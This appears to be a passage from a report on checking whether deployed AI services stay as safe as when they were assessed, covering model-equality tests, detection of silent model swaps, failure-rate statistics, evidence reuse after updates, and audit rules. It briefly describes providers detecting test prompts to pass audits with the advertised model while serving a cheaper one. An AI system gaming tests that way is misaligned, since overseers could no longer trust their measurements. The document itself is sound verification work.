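A dishonest provider could pass fixed tests by recognising them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that detect test questions and answer them with the advertised model, but use a cheaper model for other queries. The verifier can make this harder by keeping some prompts secret and sending them from ordinary customer accounts.

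### Testing whether two sets of replies come from the same model

Suppose the verifier saved some of the invented agent's replies during the window and wants to know whether the same model wrote this month's replies. Different wording proves little, because even an unchanged model rarely answers the same way twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a statistical test for this problem:

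1. Choose 25 prompts. Collect about 10 replies to each from a trusted reference and 10 from the service under test, making 250 on each side. The reference can be a published model or the same service at an earlier date.
2. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. Their similarity is the number of positions at which both have the same token.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets:

   distance = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the new set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

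4. Mix all the replies, divide them at random into two new sets, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a distance as large as the original one, conclude that the models differ.

As a simplified example, suppose two replies from the same set match at 12 of 50 positions on average. If replies from different sets also match at 12 positions, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 6, and step 4 shows whether chance could easily produce a distance that large.

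The test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. In simulations, Gao and colleagues tried it on altered copies of five models. Some were *quantised*, meaning they stored their numbers less precisely to save computing power, and others had a hidden statistical watermark in their text. The test's median *power*, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. Its power was much lower when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit numbers.

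Complete replacements were easier to detect. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 different models, the test always distinguished them, except for pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it could miss the difference about a quarter of the time. It also detected further training more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial *endpoints*, each a particular model from a particular provider, in the summer of 2024. They used a stricter 1% false-alarm level, and each audit cost less than $1. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as if the provider had substituted another company's model. Liang co-founded one of the providers, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but Gao and colleagues state that no provider saw the results before publication.

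A detected difference is not necessarily harmful. On a coding test, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. A detected difference therefore gives a verifier reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the system has become less safe.

### Cheaper tests for small changes

Checking an endpoint every hour with this test would cost about $146 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Their alternative, which costs about 14 cents a year, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return. Some providers report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the cheaper test compares the averages of these probabilities from two periods. It could often detect a model that had received only one step of further training.

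Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They had no independent record of when the models changed. Of the four providers they asked, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new serving software. It also requires probabilities that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reported.

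Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a test that needs no probabilities. They set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time, but a few leave two tokens almost tied, and the model alternates between them. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The test uses five of these prompts, with 50 reference answers to each and three new answers at each later check.

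Three answers to a single prompt would be too few. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row 25% of the time, and would then appear to always give that token. Chauvin and colleagues reduced such errors by averaging over the five prompts. In live monitoring, they counted a change only if the average stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four.

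Researchers found changes in 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one change. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model with twice as many parameters. Customers who hadn't read the changelog could have kept using the old name without realising the model had changed.

Eight changes in that time is a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. The studies used different methods and endpoints, so neither rate necessarily applies to the invented agent. If changes occurred at random, the chance of at least one in 12 months would be 58% at the lower rate and 91% at the higher rate. For a 28-day window, the chances would be 6% and 17%.

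### Honest settings and partial substitution

A sensitive test will also respond to ordinary changes in settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that one audit flagged a small change in temperature 8% of the time, a large change in reasoning effort 61% of the time, and a different underlying model 78% of the time. A positive result from this audit therefore does little to distinguish a new model from a new effort setting. Either change could matter to a buyer who relies on earlier tests, as the complaints about Claude Code show.

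A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a test for this. The test measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. It then adjusts for settings that affect all the replies, counts the replies that still look unusual, and compares the result with a threshold based on many legitimate settings.

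With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, whose threshold allowed for the same legitimate settings, never detected the substitution in the comparable experiments.

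However, the new test also failed completely in one experiment, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. A buyer would particularly want to detect that substitution, because customers might not notice much difference in style. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so an outsider could not use it on most proprietary systems.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show sameness

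Comparing replies can reveal that a system has changed, but the buyer mainly needs to know whether failures have become more common. The number of trials needed in each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the change. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the verifier needs:

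n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300 trials in each period

Detecting a change in the rate of rare failures takes far more data. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 severe incidents per 100,000 tasks would take about 2.4 million tasks in each period. The invented agent would need about 165 days to handle that many, so the buyer would have to wait that long after a change to learn whether the rate of severe incidents had doubled.

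A smaller test can easily miss a real change. Suppose the invented agent fails 5 of 500 test tasks before an update and 10 of 500 afterwards. The developer could truthfully report no statistically significant change, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in failure rate runs from a fall of about 0.5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.5. With 500 trials in each period, the test would miss a real doubling from 1% to 2% about three times in four.

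This way of testing gives developers a reason to collect little data, because a smaller test is less likely to find a difference. An *equivalence test* instead requires evidence that any difference is small. The verifier first chooses a margin, the largest difference the buyer could accept, and counts the systems as equivalent only if the data rule out any larger difference. The whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie within the margin, which keeps the chance of wrongly accepting a difference as large as the margin to about 5%.

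Suppose the buyer in the invented example could accept a difference of up to one percentage point in either direction. The 500-trial test fails, because its 90% interval extends to a rise of about 2.3 points. With 1,700 trials in each period and 17 failures in both, the interval would extend about 0.6 points either side of zero, and the test would pass. If the true rate is 1% in both periods, 1,700 trials give about an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin would require about four times as many trials.

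A buyer who cares only whether the agent has become worse can use a one-sided test, which needs about 1,200 trials in each period for the same one-point margin. For either test, the verifier should set the margin before seeing the results and base it on the harm the extra failures would cause. A one-point margin might be reasonable for minor mistakes, but for severe incidents it would allow a thousand extra per 100,000 tasks.

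Very large samples create the opposite problem. If each version of the invented agent handled 200,000 tasks, and minor incidents rose from 1.0% to 1.1%, the increase would be statistically significant but well within a margin of half a percentage point. The verifier could correctly report that the agent had changed, but too little to matter to the buyer.

Frequent checks need a stricter threshold, because a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year on a system that never changed. The verifier could run a small test every day and a larger one only when the small test raises an alarm.

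### When the users have changed instead

The failure rate can also rise because customers start asking for different things, a change that version logs and file hashes can't show. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made sycophancy more dangerous.

To check for such a change, the verifier can sort tasks into types and compare their shares. For the invented agent, the results might be:

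| Type of task | Share in the window | Share three months later | Minor incident rate in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 20% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Order enquiries | 60% | 45% | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 20% | 25% | 1.0% |

Multiplying each share by its incident rate and adding the results gives an overall rate of 1.1% in the window. With the later shares, the same agent would have a rate of about 1.4%. If the developer's later records show 1.8%, the new mix of tasks explains less than half of the increase, and the verifier should look for another cause.

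The comparison works only if the same method sorts the tasks in both periods. If the developer has replaced its classifier, the verifier should run the new one on the old conversations too. The same applies to software that counts attempts to trick the agent, since a better detector would make attacks seem more common.

The calculation also assumes that each type of task is as difficult as before. If refund requests stayed at 20% but more of them came from people using a new trick, the calculation would still give the same expected incident rate. The verifier should therefore read a sample of recent conversations of each type, especially where the agent can spend money or reveal personal data.

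## Using evidence from before a change

When a system has changed, a verifier has to decide how much weight to give records from before the change. In the invented example, a new version of the support agent replaced the old one on day 15, halfway through the 400,000 tasks. The new version handled 200,000 tasks with no severe incidents, which gives a 95% upper bound on the incident rate of about 1 in 67,000 tasks, so the buyer's claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000 fails. The old version had no severe incidents either, so counting all 400,000 tasks lowers the bound to about 1 in 133,000, and the claim passes.

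The claim needs about 300,000 clean tasks, and the current version supplies 200,000. The other 100,000 have to come from the older version's 200,000, so the claim passes only if each older task counts at least about half as much as a current one. This assumes that the log is complete for both versions.

### Full reuse, no reuse and fixed discounts

| How much each older task counts | Tasks counted | 95% upper bound | Buyer's claim |
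|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 400,000 | 1 in 133,000 | Passes |
| Three-quarters | 350,000 | 1 in 117,000 | Passes |
| Half | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Only just passes |
| A quarter | 250,000 | 1 in 83,000 | Fails |
| Not at all | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | Fails |

Reusing all the evidence from before a change means treating the two versions as one system. This might be reasonable if the change only corrected a spelling mistake in a greeting, but not if it replaced the model.

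Ignoring the older tasks is the most cautious choice, but it has drawbacks. If the hypothetical developer released a new version every two weeks, no version would reach 300,000 tasks, and the buyer could never confirm the claim, however safe the agent was. The developer would also have a reason to postpone safety fixes, because each fix would reset the count to zero.

A fixed discount is a compromise, but a weight such as one-half is hard to defend without knowing what it assumes. Suppose the new version causes severe incidents at most c times as often as the older one. If the new version's rate is λ, the older version's rate was at least λ/c. With m tasks on the older version and n on the new one, the probability that neither has an incident is at most:

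e^(−λ(n + m/c))

This is the formula for a clean log, with each older task counting as 1/c of a current one. A weight of one-half is therefore justified if the buyer is certain that the update at most doubled the rate of severe incidents. The buyer can't establish this from the logs, because detecting a doubling would take far more tasks than either version handled.

The weight given to earlier evidence should also depend on the type of failure. If only the new version can change delivery addresses, the first 200,000 tasks provide no evidence about how often it will send parcels to strangers, so they should have zero weight for that failure.

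Insurers use a related method called credibility weighting, which combines a customer's short record with data from a broader group. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies it to driverless cars that move into new operating conditions. An insurer that sets the weight wrongly can correct the price at the next renewal, but the buyer of an AI system must decide before signing.

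### Adding a no-worse-than belief

A *no-worse-than belief* is a stated probability that a changed system or setting is at least as safe as the earlier one. Unlike full reuse of the earlier evidence, it allows for the possibility that the change reduced safety. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine this belief with the records from before and after the change.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a self-driving car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They count exposure in scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic situations. The calculation has four steps:

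1. Count the scenarios without a failure in each season, m in winter and n in summer.
2. State the beliefs. In the example, the assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because hazardous scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.
3. Consider every probability distribution for the two failure rates that fits these beliefs. Weight each pair of rates, x for winter and y for summer, by the probability that it would produce two clean records, (1 − x)^m × (1 − y)^n.
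4. For each distribution, calculate the confidence that the summer rate is no more than 1 in 1,000. Report the lowest result.

The paper reports that 200 clean summer scenarios give a confidence of 84.4% without winter evidence and about 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. It estimates that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit then levels off, because the limit depends on the stated beliefs as well as the amount of winter driving.

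The ratio of 1,000 to 120 is specific to this example and would differ with other beliefs, limits or amounts of driving. The study changes only the environment, with the car's software fixed, and leaves changes to the system for future work. It omits the proof of its theorem and doesn't show how the shares of 14% and 9% lead to 90% confidence.

### When the system itself has changed

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, cover changes to the system as well as its environment, and publish a formula for the worst case. The inputs are:

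- θ, the confidence that each version meets an ambitious goal, meaning that its failure rate is at or below ε
- φ, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one
- p, the limit the new version has to meet
- m and n, the numbers of clean tasks on the old and new versions

If φ is greater than θ and θ is greater than 50%, the lowest justified confidence is very nearly G / (G + H + K), where:

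G = (θ + φ − 1) × e^(−ε(m + n))

H = (1 − φ) × e^(−pn)

K = (φ − θ) × e^(−p(m + n))

Each term represents a situation that the beliefs allow. In G, both versions only just meet the goal. In H, the old version was practically perfect and the new one only just exceeds the limit. In K, both only just exceed the limit. H weakens the case for the new version most, because a clean record for the old version is no evidence against H.

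In the seasonal example, this formula gives about 85% for 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, not the 89.9% in the 2026 paper. It is hard to explain the difference without the omitted proof, so the paper's figures are best treated as an illustration.

For the invented agent, suppose the buyer sets the same goal as before, 1 severe incident in 10 million tasks, and is 60% confident that each version meets it. The results depend on the no-worse-than belief:

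| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Lowest justified confidence in the buyer's limit |
|---|---|
| Older record ignored | 92% |
| 70% | 87% |
| 80% | 93% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 95% | 98% |

To reach 95%, the buyer has to be at least 86% confident that the new version is no worse. At 90%, the 200,000 older tasks count as about 85,000 current ones, or 0.43 each, compared with 0.12 in the seasonal example.

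In the 70% row, using the older record surprisingly gives less confidence than ignoring it. The buyer's beliefs allow for the possibility that the older version was terrible and the new one is very good. The older version's clean log rules this out, which removes some of the buyer's reasons for expecting the new version to be good.

A very long earlier record can also reduce confidence. In one of the 2021 examples, a company is 90% confident that its self-driving car meets a goal a hundred times stricter than the human fatality rate, and 95% confident that a second city is no more dangerous than the first. Without the first city's record, the company needs about 76 million fatality-free miles in the second city to be 95% confident that the car matches human drivers. With 460 million fatality-free miles in the first city, the formula lowers this to about 17 million. Beyond 460 million, additional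 miles in the first city increase the number needed in the second.

This is because a longer record makes it more likely that the car was practically perfect in the first city, and none of the stated beliefs rules out such a car being inadequate in the second. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this worst case unreasonable. They suggest checking whether the assessor has left out a belief that the evidence supports, but warn against choosing beliefs because they give the most favourable result. The buyer should therefore settle on all the probabilities before running the calculation.

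The formula covers only records without failures. If the older version had caused a severe incident and the developer had released the new one to fix it, the buyer would need a different calculation.

### What could justify the belief

A no-worse-than belief needs its own evidence, and some kinds of change provide more of it than others. The strongest example in the 2021 paper is a system that gains an independent safety monitor. If the monitor can only stop dangerous actions, the new system fails only where the old one would have failed too. This would apply to the invented agent if the developer changed nothing except to add a rule that blocks any reply containing a postal address. Even then, some doubt remains, because added safety equipment occasionally makes things worse.

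Fixing known defects provides weaker support, because a fix can introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues would limit φ according to how often fixes have reduced reliability in systems of similar complexity with similar approval processes. Better development methods provide even weaker support. They make a good result more likely in general, but the new version may still be unusually poor for its process, or the old version unusually good for its own.

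A retrained model doesn't fit any of these cases well. Retraining can alter most of a model's weights, so a developer can't point to the part that changed and show that the rest works as before. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) warn that repairs to learned systems may not reduce failures, and that the failure rate might go up and down from one repair to the next.

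Experience with chatbots supports this warning. Six of the seven kinds of misbehaviour tabulated earlier for GPT-5.4 were more common in use than they had been with the previous model. The seven were selected from 20, and none is the kind of severe incident the buyer worries about, but the increases make it hard to assume that a newer model is at least as safe in every respect.

The developer's release history is probably the best way to estimate the chance that the next release is no worse. Suppose the developer in our example has replaced its model 20 times, and the rate of minor incidents rose after two of those releases. A simple estimate of that chance is (18 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 86%, which is just enough for the buyer. If the rate had risen after three releases, the estimate would be 82%, which is too low. The estimate holds only if the developer measured each release well enough to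 notice a rise, and if severe incidents follow the same pattern as minor ones.

The buyer can also assess each type of incident separately. The day 15 release replaced the model behind the privacy check but not the refund cap's code, so tasks from before it are better evidence about oversized refunds than about leaked personal data. Running both versions on the same saved conversations would help, as long as testers look for new failures as well as checking that the old ones are gone.

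### "Proven in use"

The safety standard IEC 61508 has a name for relying on past operation. A component may count as *proven in use* if it has run for long enough without failing. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter critical of the standard's guidance, describes how strict the conditions are:

- The software must be exactly the same version throughout.
- The operating conditions and the mix of inputs must match the intended future use.
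- Somebody or something must have detected every failure.

Supporting a claim to the lowest reliability level for critical equipment with 99% confidence takes nearly 500,000 hours of operation without a failure, or 57 years on a single machine. The chapter firmly rejects the idea that an assessor could relax the conditions slightly and accept slightly less confidence. Software contains many points at which a tiny difference in input leads to completely different behaviour, so a small change in use may have a large effect.

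Salako and colleagues think it is reasonable to call the standard too harsh. They accept that a small change can drastically reduce reliability, but they consider this rare and regard records from before the change as somewhat less relevant, not worthless. Their position is sensible for ordinary software with a good record of past changes, but that record is still needed to establish how rare harmful changes are.

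The argument against reusing earlier evidence is strong when a model has been retrained. Nobody can read a model's weights and confirm that an update affected only what the developer intended, and small changes in wording can greatly alter a language model's answers. A stricter view rules out reuse for any system with learned components, but the argument is weaker when the model hasn't changed, because file fingerprints can show that the weights are identical. The main uncertainty is then whether next year's inputs will resemble last year's.

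Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) take a middle position in their templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems with learned components. Their template for changes requires developers to argue that each agreed change is adequate, properly implemented and correctly deployed.

Another way to preserve evidence is to keep part of the system unchanged. The chapter on IEC 61508 describes a design by Littlewood and Rushby in which a complex main system has a very simple backup that can always bring it to a safe state. Suppose testing shows that the main system fails dangerously on 1 in 1,000 demands, and the assessor puts the chance of any fault in the backup at 1 in 1,000. If a shared cause could defeat both on 1 in 100,000 demands, the probability of a dangerous failure is at most about:

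1/100,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) = 1.1 in 100,000

A backup helps when an agent is updated frequently, because each new model would have to demonstrate only the 1 in 1,000 failure rate, which takes about 3,000 demands without a failure instead of 300,000. The evidence for the backup would carry over from version to version. But the backup has to recognise every dangerous action, which is feasible for an oversized refund and much harder for a misleading promise to a customer.

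### Staged release

Developers often release a new system to a few users and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues formalise this for driverless cars:

1. Before the first stage, the decision-maker states a probability P that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap, such as a crash. The decision-maker also sets the chance of avoiding mishaps that each later stage must have.
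2. The system operates for a period without a mishap.
3. The decision-maker considers a further period k times as long, measured in use rather than calendar time. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first period. The chance of no mishap in the further period is then:

   [P + (1 − P) × x^(k + 1)] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value of x that gives the lowest result. The decision-maker then allows the largest k that meets the requirement, and repeats the calculation after each clean stage.

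In one example, P is 80% and each further stage must have a 90% chance of no mishap, which allows k = 3. One car drives for a month without a mishap. This supports three more vehicle-months, so three cars can drive for the next month. That makes four clean vehicle-months, which support another 12, more than enough for nine cars to drive for a month. The fleet then has 13 clean vehicle-months, which support another 39, so the nine cars can continue for a little over four months.

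Ordinary road cars are too complex for anyone to be 80% confident that they have no faults. The example instead assumes 80% confidence in a mishap rate so low that it adds little risk over a short test. The same assumption would not work for the invented agent. Its 200,000 clean tasks would support another 600,000, but even if it met the goal of 1 severe incident in 10 million tasks, there would be about a 6% chance of one in those 600,000. That is too high to ignore when the total allowance is 10%.

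The model also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues say that for fast-developing consumer cars, it applies only for short periods between upgrades, unless the developer can convincingly show that each upgrade does no harm. If a new version arrives partway through a staged release, the release therefore requires the same belief that the new version is no worse than the old one.

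Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, rejects the approach. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that using early mishap-free driving to justify more driving exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that testing without a driver is unsafe and that expanding it in stages won't fix this. He would instead base confidence on the safety case, the full argument and evidence that the system is safe enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) had already proposed basing deployment decisions on engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture as well as on testing.

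The staged example supports his concern. The 90% requirement applies only after the first clean month. During that month there is no operating evidence, and the stated belief guarantees only an 80% chance of avoiding a mishap. The people who share the road with the first car bear the highest risk, usually without agreeing to it.

Bishop and colleagues' paper contains a partial answer to the talk, though it does not respond to it directly. They argue that nobody can collect enough evidence before extensive use for systems with extreme safety requirements, and that calculating the risk of each stage at least lets a decision-maker keep it to an acceptable level. They present this as more modest than certifying a system for its whole lifetime. The answer is reasonable if the initial 80% comes from a good safety case, which is close to what Koopman wants, but it fails if a developer picks the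 number because the first stage requires it.

A support agent can avoid much of this conflict. In the first stage, the invented agent could draft replies and propose refunds, with an employee approving each one. The developer would collect evidence about the agent's mistakes while keeping most of them from reaching customers. But an employee who approved everything without checking would let the mistakes through and leave them out of the record.

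### A driverless-car record that pools versions

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes one of the largest records of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, or 95% fewer, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three.

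An outside count also looks favourable. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an insurer-funded road-safety institute, estimates that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

Waymo breaks its results down by city and type of crash, but apparently not by software version. The 271.3 million miles therefore seem to combine many releases, and a bad release could go unnoticed in the average. If all three serious crashes had involved a single release that drove five million miles, that release would have had 0.6 serious crashes per million miles, nearly three times the human rate, but the published total would be the same.

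The company says it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a software release is safe enough before deploying it, and that the data page serves as "retrospective validation". This is a fair use of pooled data. A long record of few crashes is evidence that the approval process has worked well on average, which gives some reason to expect the next release to be no worse. But the record is not direct evidence about the release now on the road.

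Waymo drives enough to test some releases separately. Its published totals for December 2025 and June 2026 imply about 15 million miles a month in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would show with 95% confidence that a release has such crashes no more often than human drivers do. A release that the whole fleet used for a month could therefore narrowly reach the required mileage, and would pass if it had no such crash.

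Crashes with any injury are more common, so counting them would give an answer sooner. At the reported rates, human drivers would have about 57 such crashes in 15 million miles and Waymo's cars about 10. If Waymo published the miles and crashes for each release, readers could check whether a new release had as low a crash rate as earlier ones.

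## How long a finding stays valid and how to renew it

Evidence from earlier versions can strengthen a finding, but the buyer still needs to know when to stop relying on the finding. A finding about past dates stays true. If the invented agent's newer version had no severe incidents from day 15 to day 28, that will still be true in five years. But applying the finding to today's agent assumes that the agent is still similar enough, and that assumption expires. A verifier can limit reliance on this assumption by giving the finding an end date and attaching *validity conditions*, which are stated facts that must stay true for the finding to remain in force.

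### What audit laws say about time

Laws on AI audits usually specify how often an audit must happen, but not how much data it must cover. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, Senate Bill 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later. It applies to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

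The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's main duties, which include following the developer's own published safety framework. The Act refers to generally accepted auditing standards but sets no minimum period for the records an auditor must examine, so an auditor could examine twelve months of records or perhaps much less.

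Under the Act, a developer must publish a new report on a model's risks when the model is new or "substantially modified", but it does not need a new audit. The developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The rule is stricter for a separate disclosure statement about the company and its owners, which the developer must renew every year or as soon as the information materially changes. A finding about an AI system could likewise expire on a fixed date, or earlier if something important changes.

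The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates very large online platforms and search engines, has more careful rules about the period an audit covers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which is in force, calls for audits at least once a year, each covering a period that starts no later than the end of the previous one. It sets no minimum window either, but a platform can't choose a month in which it complied and leave the other eleven unexamined. X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), for example, covers a full year, from August 24, 2023 to August 23, 2024. If a platform broke a rule for only part of the period, the auditor should state that in the report.

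The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply, rely more on reassessment after changes than on regular audits. Providers must assess a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, before selling it and again after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. If an outside body certifies the system, the certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system.

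The Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets a shorter interval. Signatories must update a model's safety report if they have reason to think the report's justification no longer holds. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for example when the model has not changed. Gomez and colleagues point out that signatories must also assess how well they manage the most serious risks and report the results to the board. Signatories can choose whether employees or outsiders do this work.

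New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor normally uses data from real hiring decisions, but may use test data if there are too few decisions for a statistically significant result. The law sets how often the audit must be repeated, but no minimum period that the data must cover.

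None of these laws would apply to the invented support agent, so its buyer would have to put the rules in the contract. The Digital Services Act's continuous sequence of periods is probably the best model for those rules, because it prevents the developer from choosing which period is examined.

It is less clear what standard the auditors should apply. During the debate in Illinois, the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could perform the audits, which does not settle how those firms should judge what they find.

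Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that fixed standards could even do harm, because a standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year. They cite ChatGPT, which went through several models and became able to handle images in less than a year. They propose a permanent board that keeps revising the methods. This would partly answer TechNet's objection, though auditors would still have to use judgment between revisions.

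### Four levels of assurance

Readers of a finding also need to know how thoroughly the auditors checked it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models:

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors still assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions through an API, with some internal information | That most of the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
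| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the system's internals, plus internal documents and staff interviews | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, records and staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
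| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout, inspections at short notice | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The assurance level describes how confident the auditors are in their findings, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

An AAL-1 conclusion might be that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors might confirm that they reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its release procedure. They would also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

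In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year, and AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 if companies and funders invested enough. The employee-level access that Anthropic granted METR in the autumn goes well beyond AAL-1, but it seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-3 because it excludes the model's architecture.

A verifier who spends three weeks on the invented developer's records would be working at roughly AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues say conclusions at that level don't stay valid for long. They also think a product audit is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model, which the invented developer may be renting from another company.

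### Conditions that end a finding

Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding list the facts it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If one of these changes materially, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor has reviewed the change. They cite a precedent from aviation, where an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must have its approval amended.

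They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change for AI. If every corrected spelling mistake ended a finding, the finding would be useless, but a condition that the system remain "substantially unchanged" would leave the developer to decide what that means. A useful condition is one that somebody other than the developer can check. For the invented agent, the conditions might be:

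| Condition | How the verifier checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is still the version the verifier examined | Daily file hashes, with regular tests of the live service | The finding on severe incidents lapses |
| The refund cap's code and limit table are unchanged | Daily file hashes | Only the finding on the cap lapses, until the verifier tests it again |
| Refund requests make up less than 25% of tasks | Weekly counts | The finding is suspended until the verifier reviews the new mix |
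| The developer sends a hash of the raw log every day | The verifier's own copies | The finding is suspended until the developer explains the gap |
| Fewer than four severe incidents occur in each 28-day period | The incident log and customer complaints | The finding is suspended while the verifier investigates |

In the earlier example, refund requests rose from 20% of tasks to 30% in three months, so the third condition would have failed even though the agent had not changed.

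The last condition suspends the finding at four severe incidents in 400,000 tasks, the number the buyer's limit allows. An agent with one-fifth of the permitted rate would reach four incidents in a given period less than 1% of the time, while an agent with three times the permitted rate would do so more than 99% of the time. If a single incident suspended the finding, even the safer agent would trigger about ten suspensions a year.

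The verifier must also choose how often to check. Monitoring studies of commercial AI services found between 0.86 and 2.4 suspected changes per service per year. If changes occur at random, the verifier must check about every 22 days at the lower rate, or every 8 days at the higher one, to keep the chance of a change between checks to 5%. Checking file hashes takes little enough effort to do daily, but the verifier may have to test a rented model through its answers.

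### Periodic, event-triggered and continuous review

Some parts of a company change much faster than others, so Brundage and colleagues recommend three review schedules. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance, safety culture and incident response, in depth once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would also trigger a review. The continuous monitoring mentioned earlier would cover everything that can change at any time, including what users ask for.

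Gomez and colleagues similarly judge that, in internal audits, findings about a model's behaviour become outdated fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who makes decisions last longest. Findings about behaviour are also the hardest to renew, because testing models requires scarce specialists and can delay releases.

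According to a cited figure from 2024, major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, about three would appear between annual audits. An annual audit could still show whether the company followed its release procedure each time, but not how the latest model behaves.

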